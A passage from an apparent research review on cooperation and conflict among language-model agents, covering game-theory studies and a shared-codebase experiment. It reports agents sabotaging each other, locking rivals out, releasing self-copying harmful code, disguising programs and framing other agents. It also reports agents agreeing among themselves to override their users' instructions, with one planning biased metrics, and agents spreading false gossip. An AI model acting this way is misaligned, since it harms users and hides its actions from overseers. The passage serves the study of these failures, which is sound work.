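Most of this drop occurred because the simulator also treated the altered choice as the agent's actual move, not because the agents lost trust in each other. If all five agents choose stag and the simulator reverses three of them, only two stag hunters remain and the hunt fails, however much the agents trust each other. Liu and colleagues therefore recorded the original choices and applied the same rule to them. By that measure, success fell only from 97% to 78%. The effect on earnings was similar. With four agents corrupted, honest agents earned an average of 1.44 points a turn, but would have earned 3.03 if everyone's original choice had counted.

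The agents mostly kept choosing stag even when many of the reports they saw listed hare. This game is more forgiving than the one with the traitor. A successful stag hunter gets 4, a hare hunter gets 2 and an unsuccessful stag hunter gets nothing, and the hunt succeeds if at least two of the other four agents join. If the others choose independently, stag is the better choice for an agent that thinks each of them is at least 39% likely to choose it. The agents were also told to help the group reach the best outcome, while El Mir and colleagues had told theirs to maximise their own scores.

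An agent was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag if every earlier report it had seen was "stag" than if none was, according to a statistical model that Liu and colleagues fitted to the choices. This is only a correlation, since much else in the game varied along with the reports. Liu and colleagues also compared the agents' choices with simple rules. One rule takes the share of stag reports so far as the chance that any other agent will hunt stag, and it matched 83% of choices. Another gives more weight to speakers whose past reports agreed with how the hunt turned out, and it matched 85%. The difference is too small to show whether the agents kept track of who was reliable.

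The design has two further limits. The groups of five had no comparison condition without corruption, so we can't tell how far the 97% was below normal. More importantly for induced conflict, an altered report was false about what the agent had chosen but true about the move that counted, so an agent that believed an altered report of "hare" would rightly expect one fewer stag hunter. A test of deception alone would alter the report but not the move, and Liu and colleagues list this as future work.

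### Gossip about strangers

Agents in a large system will often have to judge partners they have never met, using what others have written about them. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (*Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, 2026) studied this with a donation game for nine agents. In each round, agents meet in pairs and one of each pair can pay 1 to give the other 5. Agents alternate between giving and receiving, and no two meet twice, so a recipient can never return the favour or take revenge. In the gossip condition, the recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

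Gossip can make generosity worthwhile even for selfish agents. Suppose that everyone helps only agents that nobody has reported for refusing to help. An agent that always helps loses 1 in this round, gains 5 in the next, and keeps alternating. Let *γ* be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an agent values the next round's payoff relative to this one's. The whole series is worth (5*γ* − 1)/(1 − *γ*²), while an agent that refuses to help gets nothing from then on, so helping is better when *γ* is above 1/5.

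The arrangement is fragile in two ways. First, universal refusal is also stable, because if everybody refuses to help regardless of the gossip, no single agent gains by being generous. Second, the arrangement depends on truthful reports, but recipients have no incentive to write them. A recipient's own future depends on what others write about it, so it is no worse off if it falsely accuses a donor.

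Gossip greatly increased cooperation. Without it, the four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models never helped anyone. With gossip and a discount factor of 0.99, DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode helped every time, o4-mini 98% of the time, Kimi-K2 73% and Qwen3 69%. At a discount factor of 0.1, too low for helping to be in a model's interest, DeepSeek-V3.1 stopped helping entirely, while GPT-4o mini helped every time. Public reviews had a similar effect in a simulated market, raising the share of high-quality goods that DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers supplied from 11% to 99%.

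A lie can turn an agent that relies on gossip against a stranger. To test this, Zhu and colleagues added two colluding attackers that praised each other, spread false criticism of the ordinary agents and never helped anyone. With most of the models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers. The researchers attribute this to capable agents checking public messages against their own experience and discounting fabricated criticism.

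The evidence for that explanation is indirect, because the result is a gap in average earnings between the two groups. The attackers could have fallen behind because the agents they refused to help reported them truthfully. Some falsely accused agents might also have lost help, but not enough to close the gap. A more direct measure would be how often agents refused to help a partner whose only bad reports came from the attackers.

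False gossip also appeared in games without attackers. In one, an agent named Jack gave up some of its own resources to help Kate, an agent running on Qwen3. Kate then falsely announced that Jack had defected and advised everyone else not to cooperate with Jack. Agents that had never met Jack had no experience of their own to check this against. In another game, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite warmly praised a donor that had given it nothing. These messages could be mistakes or attempts at strategy. Cooperation remained high in many of these games, so the groups could evidently tolerate some false gossip.

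### True records that undermine trust

Accurate information about the past can also weaken cooperation. The games from *The Memory Curse* described earlier mixed agents with short and long memories, but in the paper's main experiment every player could see the same number of past rounds. The researchers varied that number from 0 to 80. Seven models each played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a trust game, for up to 500 rounds.

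Cooperation fell as memory grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see two past rounds, but only 21% when it could see 80. Gemma-3-12B fell from 51% to just under 10% in the trust game. Some of the 18 declines were much smaller, such as Mistral-7B's fall from 38% to 35% in the trust game. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more at every memory length of two rounds or more. Having no memory usually reduced cooperation, since an agent that cannot see what its partner did cannot reciprocate.

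The decline likely happened because one defection provokes another, and both stay in the agents' context for the next 80 rounds, where they can justify further retaliation. To test whether the content of the history mattered and not just its length, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the prompt for the trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested.

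This is one of the clearest demonstrations that false information about a partner changes how agents treat it, although here the false record made them more cooperative. The game, the payoffs and the amount of text were the same, and only the recorded past differed. A forged record of betrayals might well have the opposite effect, but that would need a separate test. Memory can also preserve cooperation that outsiders would rather see end, as discussed in a later section on collusion.

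As the agents' memories grew, words such as "trust" and "sustain" became rarer in their written reasoning, falling by 57% for GPT-OSS-20B, while words such as "betray" and "risk" remained about as common. Word counts are a crude guide to reasoning, since an agent may write "betray" while explaining why it will not do so, but they suggest that these agents stopped expecting cooperation to be worthwhile and did not come to see their partners as more dangerous.

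Asking agents to write out their reasoning often made the decline worse. In the game where this had the largest effect on Llama-3.3-70B, the model with 80 rounds of memory always cooperated if it gave only its decision, but cooperated 7% of the time if it reasoned first. The kind of reasoning also mattered. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on public goods game examples that focused on long-term benefits. With 80 rounds of memory, this training raised its cooperation from 50% to almost 100% in that game and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which was not in the training examples.

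Such training would not suit every setting. The retrained agents played against copies of themselves, which were equally inclined to cooperate. An agent that keeps cooperating regardless of its partner's record would do badly if that partner kept betraying it, as Qwen did in the stag hunt.

### Why one level of suspicion cannot suit every case

Qwen trusted a proven traitor, while GPT-4o sometimes distrusted partners that had done nothing wrong. Training models toward a level of suspicion between these two would not be enough to fix the problem, and Anthropic's two trust tests, introduced in the first section, show why.

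In the first test, one of four scouts sometimes lied to a listener. The researchers compared the models with two simple policies, one that trusts everyone by averaging all the reports and one that ignores a scout as soon as two others have contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the best achievable result. Anthropic concludes that all of its models understand in the abstract that sources have their own interests, but are not disposed to act on this without a prompt.

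In the second test, called a hidden profile, individual members of a group privately held the facts that pointed to the right choice. Groups of every model except Mythos 5 chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of episodes. A correct result needed at least three of the four votes, which would happen 31% of the time (5 cases out of 16) if every agent voted by tossing a coin. Most of the models did little better than chance, and some did worse because discussion of the shared facts led them toward the wrong option.

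The claim that contradicted the others was false in the scout test but decisive in the hidden profile. An instruction to discount any claim that contradicts the majority would help the listener ignore the liar, but it would also make the groups more likely to dismiss the member who was right. An instruction to give such claims more weight would do the opposite.

An agent that cannot verify accusations against its colleagues risks either distrusting innocent ones or missing real saboteurs. Suppose it receives 20 warnings, each accusing a different colleague of sabotaging its work, and 10 are true. The true warnings tend to sound more plausible, so the agent can use plausibility to decide which to believe. With a low threshold, it might believe 9 of the true warnings and 6 of the false ones. With a high threshold, it might believe 5 of the true ones and only 1 of the false ones. Raising the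 threshold means the agent wrongly suspects five fewer colleagues but leaves four more saboteurs undetected.

The agent can improve on both counts only by learning to tell true warnings from false ones. It might look at the logs, ask a second witness, or check whether the source has been right before. The scout test allowed such comparisons. They were harder in the hidden profile because no other member held the decisive fact, so the group had to judge it on its content and on the word of the agent that supplied it.

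Mythos 5 had the best results in both tests, so doing well on one does not require doing worse on the other. But part of the hidden-profile problem would remain even if agents trusted each other exactly as much as they should, because they cannot believe or doubt a fact that nobody has told them.

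## Identity labels that divide agents into camps

An agent often learns something about its partners before they act. System prompts, agent names and message headers can reveal which model a partner runs on. This information can affect whom an agent listens to, even though it is no evidence of whether the partner will keep a promise. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put models from several developers into one group and changed only what the agents knew about each other's identity.

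### An election and a series of removals

The groups had 9, 12 or 25 agents, drawn from three, four or five families of openly available models, such as Gemma and Qwen. In each round, every agent cast a vote and sent it, with a short message, to two agents of its choice. Agents saw only the messages addressed to them.

In the leader election, a group had 20 rounds to give one candidate at least three-quarters of the votes. In the exclusion game, each agent voted every round to remove one other agent, and an agent left the game if about two-thirds of those remaining voted against it. The group won if it shrank to the size of its smallest family in time, so a group with four families of three had to remove nine of its twelve members.

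The whole group succeeded or failed together in both games. No agent gained anything if the leader or the survivors came from its own family, and the instructions did not suggest forming groups.

The researchers compared four conditions. In the first, agents saw no family names, and in the second they saw the true ones. In the third, the researchers shuffled the names so that every agent saw false names for itself and the others. In the fourth, they replaced the names with colours such as teal and coral. They ran each version of each game 50 times.

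### How to measure a camp

Del Giudice and colleagues use the term "factionalism" for the splitting of a group along such labels, and they measure it from the record of messages and votes. Suppose agent A writes to agent B in four rounds, each time naming the candidate it backs, and B votes for that candidate in three of the four rounds that follow. The link from A to B has a strength of 3/4. If A never writes to B, the link has a strength of zero.

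One test compares the average link between agents that share a label with the average link between agents with different labels. In the exclusion game with three families of three agents and true names, links within a family were 4.7 times as strong as links across families.

In the other test, an algorithm sorts the agents into communities without using the labels, based on how often their votes matched after contact. A score then measures how closely these communities correspond to the labels. It is close to 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they coincide. The researchers report factionalism only when both tests give statistically significant results.

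These tests show which agents act alike, but not who persuaded whom. If agent B votes the same way as agent A, B may have intended to do so before A wrote anything. A weak link between two agents can mean either that they disagreed or that they never spoke.

### The name matters more than the model

Camps appeared in all 24 experiments with true or shuffled names and in none of the 12 without names. The table gives the range of community scores.

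| | Leader election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No names | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True names | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled names | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |

When agents were given false names, they formed camps based on those names. In one election message, a Qwen model labelled GPT appealed to "a fellow Gpt agent" and warned that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence." The camps significantly matched the models' real families in only two of twelve experiments. Both had families of four, three and two, so giving every agent a false name required putting all the members of one real family under the same name.

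The agents were unlikely to notice the error. When the researchers asked the models which family they belonged to without giving them a name, the models answered correctly 35% of the time. When the prompt included a false name, the models repeated it 78% of the time and gave the true one 11% of the time.

Colour labels also produced camps in every experiment. Because colours have no reputation that agents could have learned in training, this result rules out the explanation that agents were acting on the reputations of Qwen or GPT. In the exclusion game with nine agents and shuffled colours, the score reached 0.95 when the camps were of equal size.

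Similar writing styles cannot explain the camps either. Models predicted text by their own family slightly better, but this was also true in the groups without names, where no camps formed. Real similarity within a family may still contribute to the camps. In elections with three families of three members each, the score was 0.53 with true names and 0.35 with shuffled names.

### What the camps cost

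True names lowered the average success rate from 96% to 81%. Groups also needed 30% more rounds and generated 55% more tokens, the units of text a model produces. The loss varied widely between games. Success fell from 100% to 96% in the nine-agent election, but from 83% to 50% in the twelve-agent exclusion game. The averages for success and rounds leave out the 25-agent exclusion game, which was so hard that only 8 of 100 groups without names won it, and none with names did.

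The voting rules help explain why camps harmed the group. Nine agents need seven votes to elect a leader, so any camp of three can block the other six. Camps might do less harm in a group that could decide by simple majority.

The researchers also gave the groups difficult science questions from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark and took the elected leader's answer as the group's. True names reduced the share of correct answers from 82% to 75% in groups of nine and from 72% to 64% in groups of twelve. Some of these groups failed because they never elected anyone, so the voting rule also affects these results.

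In one of these games, however, the names also seem to have led an agent away from the right answer. A Qwen agent had the correct option but voted for another Qwen agent that had a wrong one, because it reasoned that Qwen models are usually reliable. By the next round, two Qwen agents had given the first agent the wrong option, and it switched to that option. The group eventually elected the agent that the first agent had voted for and gave the wrong answer.

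### Preferring one's own camp is not yet hostility

An agent that votes for its own camp's candidate is not necessarily acting against anyone. All the agents in the election wanted the group to agree on a leader, so a deadlock between camps is a failure to coordinate, even if each camp blocks the others by staying loyal to its own candidate.

The exclusion game comes closer to conflict, because every agent has to vote against someone. One agent named Gemma proposed removing a GPT agent, arguing that this would mean "cutting Gpt from 3 to 2 while keeping all other factions at 3." It was planning around rival factions, although the game had not assigned it any.

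A more innocent explanation is that the labels helped the agents coordinate. The group had to agree on a target and only the labels distinguished one agent from another, so "start with the GPT agents" was a convenient rule. The high scores for meaningless colours fit this explanation well. The instructions also left unclear whether removed agents would share in the win, so some agents may have been trying to protect themselves and their allies.

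The community score measures only which agents vote together, so it cannot show whether the camps are hostile to one another. A better test would record how often agents targeted other camps when they could just as easily have targeted their own, and whether the targets retaliated.

Other research suggests that models' underlying preference for their own group may be slight. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models conformed to a majority of their peers 13.3% of the time when they knew nothing about the peers' identity, and 16.7% of the time when the majority belonged to their own group. In a 1990 experiment with people, the corresponding rates were 32% and 58%. When groups were based on model family, the increase was not statistically significant, although 10 of the 12 models conformed more often to their own group.

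The rules of the election may turn a slight preference for one's own camp into a sharp division. When agents are slightly more likely to write to their own camp, its members receive more of the same information, which gives them more reason to vote alike and write to each other again. Del Giudice and colleagues did not test this directly. They used fairly small open models, let each agent contact only two others per round, and left closed models and richer tasks to future work.

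### Similarity as a reason to cooperate

Information about identity can also bring agents together. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators got 2 points each and two defectors got 1 each. If only one player defected, it got 3 and the other got nothing. The researchers told each model that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own, and that the other agent had the same information.

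When the instructions did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at high similarity, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level, GPT-4o chose more or less at random, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity but never at 100%.

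Kundu and colleagues explain the switch with a simple model. Suppose an agent intends to defect and expects its partner to do the same, which would bring it 1 point. It then considers cooperating instead. If a similar partner has a probability *b* of changing its mind in the same way, cooperating brings 2*b* points on average, which is better than 1 when *b* is above 1/2. If each player gets 3 extra points whenever the other cooperates, cooperating brings 5*b* and the threshold falls to 1/5. Three of the five AI models the researchers tested with these payoffs did start cooperating at much lower scores.

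This reasoning is controversial because the agent's choice does not cause its partner's choice. It is sound under evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do. Causal decision theorists reject it and recommend defection however similar the players are. GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning tended to follow causal decision theory.

An agent that reasons like this can be manipulated with a false score. In one test, the researchers told the agents that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which are unrelated to how an agent plays. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when the score was high. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated such scores as noise, though they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Some models also cooperated much less when the instructions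 described how different the agents were instead of how similar.

Even an honestly calculated similarity score depends on how similarity is measured. When the researchers based it on how often models agreed on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the scores were low and the players earned an average of 1.02 points, so almost everyone defected. When the models read each other's answers and explanations to the same questions and judged the similarity themselves, the average rose to 1.62. Someone who wanted two agents to distrust each other could choose the measure that makes them look less similar.

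These results are consistent with the camps in the election. In both cases, agents cooperated more readily with partners they had been told were like themselves. The prisoner's dilemma has only two players, so this preference leaves nobody out. In a group with several labels, it strengthens some relationships and weakens others.

### Agents that believe they are playing themselves

The strongest claim of similarity is that an agent's partner is the same model. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested the effect of this claim in a 20-round public goods game. In each round, each of two players received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool. The pool was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally, so each contributed point returned only 0.8 to the contributor but also gave 0.8 to the partner.

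The researchers told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and others that they were playing themselves. In the first two experiments the second claim was false, because GPT-4o always played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick always played Qwen3. The researchers also told each model to prioritise collective welfare or its own payoff, or gave it neither goal.

The effect of the claim depended on those goals. The table shows how much the claim changed the average contribution per round in the first experiment when both players had the same goal.

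| | Both told to serve the group | Both told to serve themselves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 |

The increase among selfish players fits the reasoning about similar partners, because a selfish agent has more to gain from cooperating if its partner is likely to do the same. The decrease among players told to serve the group is harder to explain. Long and Teplica suggest that these models may have become wary of an equally capable partner, but the models rarely discussed the matter in their reasoning.

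The wording of the prompts may have contributed to the suspicion. The first experiment repeated the rules and the opponent's name before every round, and in one game Claude Sonnet 4 referred to a "SEVENTH reminder" with "increasing emphasis on the competitive framing." The second experiment reworded the prompts and dropped both the reminders and the request for reasoning. The differences were much smaller, and for Llama and Qwen3 the increase among selfish players became a slight decrease.

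In a third experiment, four copies of the same model played together, so the claim that each was playing itself was true. Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when it was told both to serve the group and that it was playing itself. It had responded the opposite way in the first experiment, but the number of players and the wording also differed. The models are now old, and five of the twelve comparisons in the third experiment were not statistically significant. Telling an agent who its partner is can probably change how much it cooperates, but the direction of the change is hard to predict.

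### When group difference becomes hostile action

None of these games gave an agent a reason to fear another group. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* adds such a reason in a simulated town of 25 people, each played by an agent with an age, an occupation and a personality. The researchers divided them at random into Group A and Group B, which had no history and no real differences.

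The researchers then kept adding statements to each agent's perceptions and memory for three simulated days. Some said that the agent felt the other group threatened its safety and resources, which psychologists call a realistic threat. Others described a symbolic threat, one to the group's values and traditions. In the remaining conditions, the statements denied one or both threats. This is a strong form of information manipulation because nothing in the town supported the claims of a threat.

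Realistic threat increased hostile actions about twice as much as symbolic threat, with estimated effects of 0.33 and 0.16 on the statistical model's scale. When a realistic threat was present, adding a symbolic one made almost no difference. In one hostile action, an agent interrupted a discussion to announce a plan to dismantle Group B.

Both kinds of threat also made agents more biased toward their own group, and this bias predicted later hostile acts. Symbolic threat increased hostility almost entirely through this bias, while realistic threat also increased it directly. Hateful language did not predict later hostile acts, so its presence in a log may be a poor warning of what agents will do next.

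Agents from the two groups made peaceful contact without being instructed to, and there was less hostility in the hour afterward. This correlation doesn't show that contact reduced hostility, and contact also gives agents opportunities to fight. When the researchers placed the two groups in separate parts of the town, total hostility fell, although members of a larger group remained more hostile than members of a smaller one.

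These agents were imitating people, so they may have reproduced what the model had learned about human conflict, whereas a coding agent has no home or traditions to defend. The result also depends heavily on the model. The researchers used Mistral Small because, in preliminary tests, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 suppressed all hostility or refused to take part. The experiment shows that a false belief about a threat can make some language-model agents attack another group, but not how often agents at work would do so.

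The study also has no condition in which agents knew their group but heard nothing about threats. In the calmest condition, agents repeatedly heard that the other group was not a threat, and their interactions stayed mostly neutral and cooperative. Group membership alone, without this reassurance, might have produced a little more friction.

### What turns a label into enmity

A label can end cooperation by lowering trust in outsiders, even if it makes no one hostile. In the four-player stag hunt, an agent should hunt stag only if the chance that all three others will do so is above 0.3. Suppose the agents belong to two camps of two, and each agent thinks its campmate will hunt stag with probability 0.9. If an agent gives each outsider a probability of 0.6, the chance that all three will hunt stag is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.32, so the agent hunts stag. If the label lowers the probability for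 each outsider to 0.5, the chance falls to 0.23 and the agent hunts hare.

An agent needs both a reason and a way to act against outsiders before it becomes an adversary. One reason is the belief that outsiders are dangerous, as in the simulated town. Another could be competition for a resource, for instance if two camps need the same limited computing time. The town experiment cannot isolate the effect of resources, because its statements about realistic threat combined them with physical safety.

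In the nine-agent exclusion game, six votes were enough to remove an agent, so two camps of three could together remove a member of the third. An agent that notices this has reason to fear the other camps even if none of them has threatened it, and it may try to have one of their members removed first. This is the security dilemma again, except that agents use the labels to judge whom to fear. It could also explain why camps were more pronounced in the exclusion game than in the election, although the two games differ in other ways.

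An experiment could separate these causes by keeping the labels the same and changing only what an agent loses when others vote it out. If agents target other camps no more often when they have more to lose from being voted out, the label is mainly a convenient way to coordinate. If they target other camps much more often, even arbitrary names could become dangerous once agents compete for something they need.

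## Conflicting instructions mistaken for hostility

Agents in Anthropic's shared-codebase experiment came into conflict without labels or rumours, because each had a task it could finish only by undoing the others' work. All three agents in an episode were copies of one model. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had already seen in real use.

### Three agents and one program

Three agents each had their own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and could reach a fourth that held an application's backend, the part that runs on a server. The backend was written in Python. The researchers asked one agent to rewrite it in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. No agent knew at the start that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes for each model, each lasting up to four hours.

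A migration replaces the old version of a program with a new one, so the backend could end up in only one of the three languages. Each instruction was reasonable by itself, and an agent working alone could have followed it without harming anyone.

### From interference to sabotage

The agents discovered each other when their work conflicted. An agent might install its Rust version, then come back and find a TypeScript version in its place. Although this could have had an innocent explanation, every model Anthropic tested quickly assumed that others were interfering with its work on purpose.

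The agents then began to protect their own work and sabotage the others'. In a dispute over a single program, one act can do both, as in the security dilemma. A script that reinstalls the Rust version whenever it disappears protects the Rust agent's work but also wipes out another agent's work each time it runs.

The sabotage became more aggressive as the episodes went on. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down competing ones, and released harmful code that could copy itself. They also concealed what they were doing. An Opus 4.8 agent planned to pass off one of its programs as a routine system monitor, and an Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its backend as a rival's so that the rival's defences would not target it.

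Some agents made harmful code look like another agent's work. With three agents on a machine, this can start a new conflict. If the Rust agent plants code that seems to come from the Go agent, the TypeScript agent may retaliate against the Go agent, which has done nothing to it. Nobody had given these agents false information about each other, but they began to produce it themselves once they were fighting.

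The belief in sabotage was probably wrong in the first few minutes, when the other agents were only doing their jobs, but retaliation soon made it true. An agent that then read the past hour's log would find plenty of evidence of hostility but might not find the misunderstanding that started it.

### How the episodes ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. In some, one agent won by force, usually by cutting off the others' access to the shared machine. In others, all but one agent became passive and refused to continue. An episode counted as a truce if all three agents agreed to a resolution, such as standing down. The remaining episodes never settled.

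Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or, in dozens of cases, never settled.

Agents reached a truce when they managed to communicate and recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. In many of these episodes they apologised in text files or in the notes attached to code changes. They removed their harmful programs, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly".

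Mythos 5 was less peaceful than the 98% figure suggests. Agents running on Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview often locked the others out before resolving the conflict productively. In some episodes, a lockout ended the fight, and the agents later reversed it and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can take forceful action more quickly. A lockout may also do damage that a later apology can't repair, for instance by interrupting a service people are using.

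Anthropic suspects that success depends partly on whether a model considers what the others are trying to do and how they will react. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this and behaved worst of the models tested. To succeed, a model must also know when to stop and defer to a person, which is hard to combine with the independence that makes agents useful.

The truce rate might be lower if the agents ran on different models. All three agents must agree to a truce, so one that keeps fighting can prevent it. Copies of one model tend to reason alike, so when one Mythos 5 agent was ready to stop, the other two usually were too. A single Opus 4.6 agent in the group might have kept the conflict going.

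### What the agents got wrong

The agents misread each other's motives, but they were right that they could not all succeed. Learning that the others were only following instructions removed the reason to punish or pre-empt a supposed saboteur. The three instructions were still incompatible, so the agents had to stand down, ask a human to decide, or agree on whose instructions to follow.

An agent may also lock other agents out to end a stalemate, without believing that they are hostile. A Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the other agents' access and described this as "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues." It weighed that harm against endless rival installations that would make the live system unusable.

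Every episode had both the false belief and the clash of goals, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the sabotage came from each. Researchers could separate them by telling the agents at the start that two colleagues have been asked for different languages. Any remaining sabotage would be due to the clash of goals. Researchers could also give all three agents the same target language but keep them unaware of each other. Any sabotage would then come from misreading interference.

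In another Anthropic experiment, groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game in a shared code repository. They had a common goal, knew about each other and could talk on a forum, but they still got in each other's way. Eighty agents running on Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the code, and 80 running on Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but both groups completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Anthropic describes this as poor coordination and mentions no sabotage. Interference alone may therefore not be enough to start a fight, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which differences mattered.

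Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts in the fantasy game by hardly touching one another's files. Agents that must all replace the same program cannot avoid conflicts this way.

### A peace that the users did not agree to

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled their dispute by agreeing to compare how well the application performed in each language and to let the winner take over the codebase.

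The Rust agent expected to win. In its written reasoning, it called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust. It reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up the codebase as they had promised, though nothing bound them to do so.

But the losing agents also abandoned the instructions of their principals, the people or organisations they were acting for. A principal might want Go because its engineers know the language or because the rest of its software uses it, and a performance test measures neither. The principals could have weighed these reasons against Rust's speed, but the agents decided among themselves.

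The losing agents were right to stop fighting, since further sabotage would not have helped any user. Anthropic compares an instruction to migrate a program to a request to buy shoes, which has unstated limits on size and price. The instruction doesn't give an agent permission to destroy other agents' work. However, the agents could have stopped without choosing a winner, by restoring the Python version, reporting the conflict and waiting for an answer.

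For the users, several of the endings amount to the same thing:

| Ending | Who gets the language they asked for |
|---|---|
| One agent locks out the others | The winning agent's user |
| All but one agent give up | The remaining agent's user |
| The agents hold a contest | The winning agent's user |
| The agents stand down and ask for help | Nobody, until a person decides |
| The conflict never settles | Nobody reliably |

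The truce rate therefore measures how often the agents made peace, not how well they served their principals. A developer who trained models only to reach truces might teach them to bargain away their instructions. The contest could even count as a mild form of collusion, because the agents set aside their users' instructions by cooperating. Unlike the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game, though, they were not trying to profit at anyone's expense.

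### When attacking pays

An agent may have a reason to attack even if it has not misjudged its opponent. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had language models play a repeated game in which every agent chooses in each period to attack or do nothing. They choose at the same time, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. The instructions ranked the outcomes from best to worst:

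1. You attack and the other agent does nothing.
2. Both agents do nothing.
3. Both agents attack.
4. You do nothing and the other agent attacks.

This is the same ranking as in the prisoner's dilemma, with attacking in place of defecting.

Chupilkin ran 320 games, 20 for each combination of four models and four versions of the game. In the baseline version, two agents played for an unknown number of periods. The other versions added a third agent, told the agents there would be exactly ten periods, or let them post public messages. The table shows how many games ended in war, meaning at least one agent attacked.

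| | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Of the 52 wars in the baseline games, 51 began in the first period, when the agents had no messages or past behaviour to misread or react to. GPT-5 explained one attack by writing that attacking guaranteed that it would avoid the worst payoff. But attacking was also the only way to get the best payoff, so a fearful agent and a greedy one would make the same choice. A game in which mutual peace ranked highest would distinguish them, because an agent would then have reason to attack only if it expected an attack.

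The agents' written reasons do not settle the question either. Chupilkin classified 28% of the baseline entries as precautionary or pre-emptive and 51% as attempts to cooperate over an unknown number of periods. These percentages mostly describe agents that kept the peace, because a game that stayed peaceful for ten periods produced 20 entries, while one with a war in the first period produced only two.

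Agents were more likely to attack in games with three agents, where 62% attacked at some point, than in games with two, where 49% did. The increase in wars was therefore not only due to having one more agent that could start one. More than one agent attacked in 51 of the 65 three-player wars. As in the stag hunt, an agent in a larger group needs to trust more partners at once.

### What a known end and a message channel changed

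Every version of the game lasted at most ten periods, and the version with a known end differed only in that the agents knew this. That knowledge was enough to make every game end in war, including all 20 games between Sonnet agents, which had never attacked in the baseline.

The agents often justified these attacks by reasoning backwards. They reasoned that in the tenth period there is no future cooperation to protect, so both agents should attack. If they know war is coming in the tenth period, they have no reason to hold back in the ninth, and so on back to the first. Three-quarters of the wars in this version did begin in the first period.

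This argument depends on the values of the outcomes and on whether payoffs added up over time, but the instructions only ranked the outcomes and specified neither. Suppose payoffs add up and the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Two agents that keep the peace for nine periods and both attack in the tenth get 9 × 3 + 2 = 29 points each. Attacking a peaceful partner earlier ends the game, so an agent that does this in the ninth period gets only 8 × 3 + 4 = 28, and one that does it in the first gets 4. With these values, nine periods of peace can be stable. If only the final outcome counts, the backward reasoning is correct and both agents should attack immediately.

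Messages appear to have reduced conflict. First-period wars fell from 51 in the baseline to 33 in the version with messages, and each version had only one war after that. But an agent could read a message only in the period after another agent posted it, so no agent had read one before its first move.

Almost all of the reduction therefore happened before any agent had read a message. The agents may have expected a partner that could communicate to be more cooperative, or the mention of a public channel may have made the game seem friendlier. Chupilkin attributes more of the reduction to the messages, which agents used to build trust and propose rules. One GPT-5 agent, for example, promised to announce any attack a period in advance. But such a promise could only affect games that were still peaceful after the first period, and such games nearly always stayed peaceful even without messages.

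### Recognising a spiral and misjudging the rival

Agents can misjudge each other even when they have a long record to study. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival states in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The two sides were competing for territory, so they had a real conflict of interest in addition to any misunderstanding.

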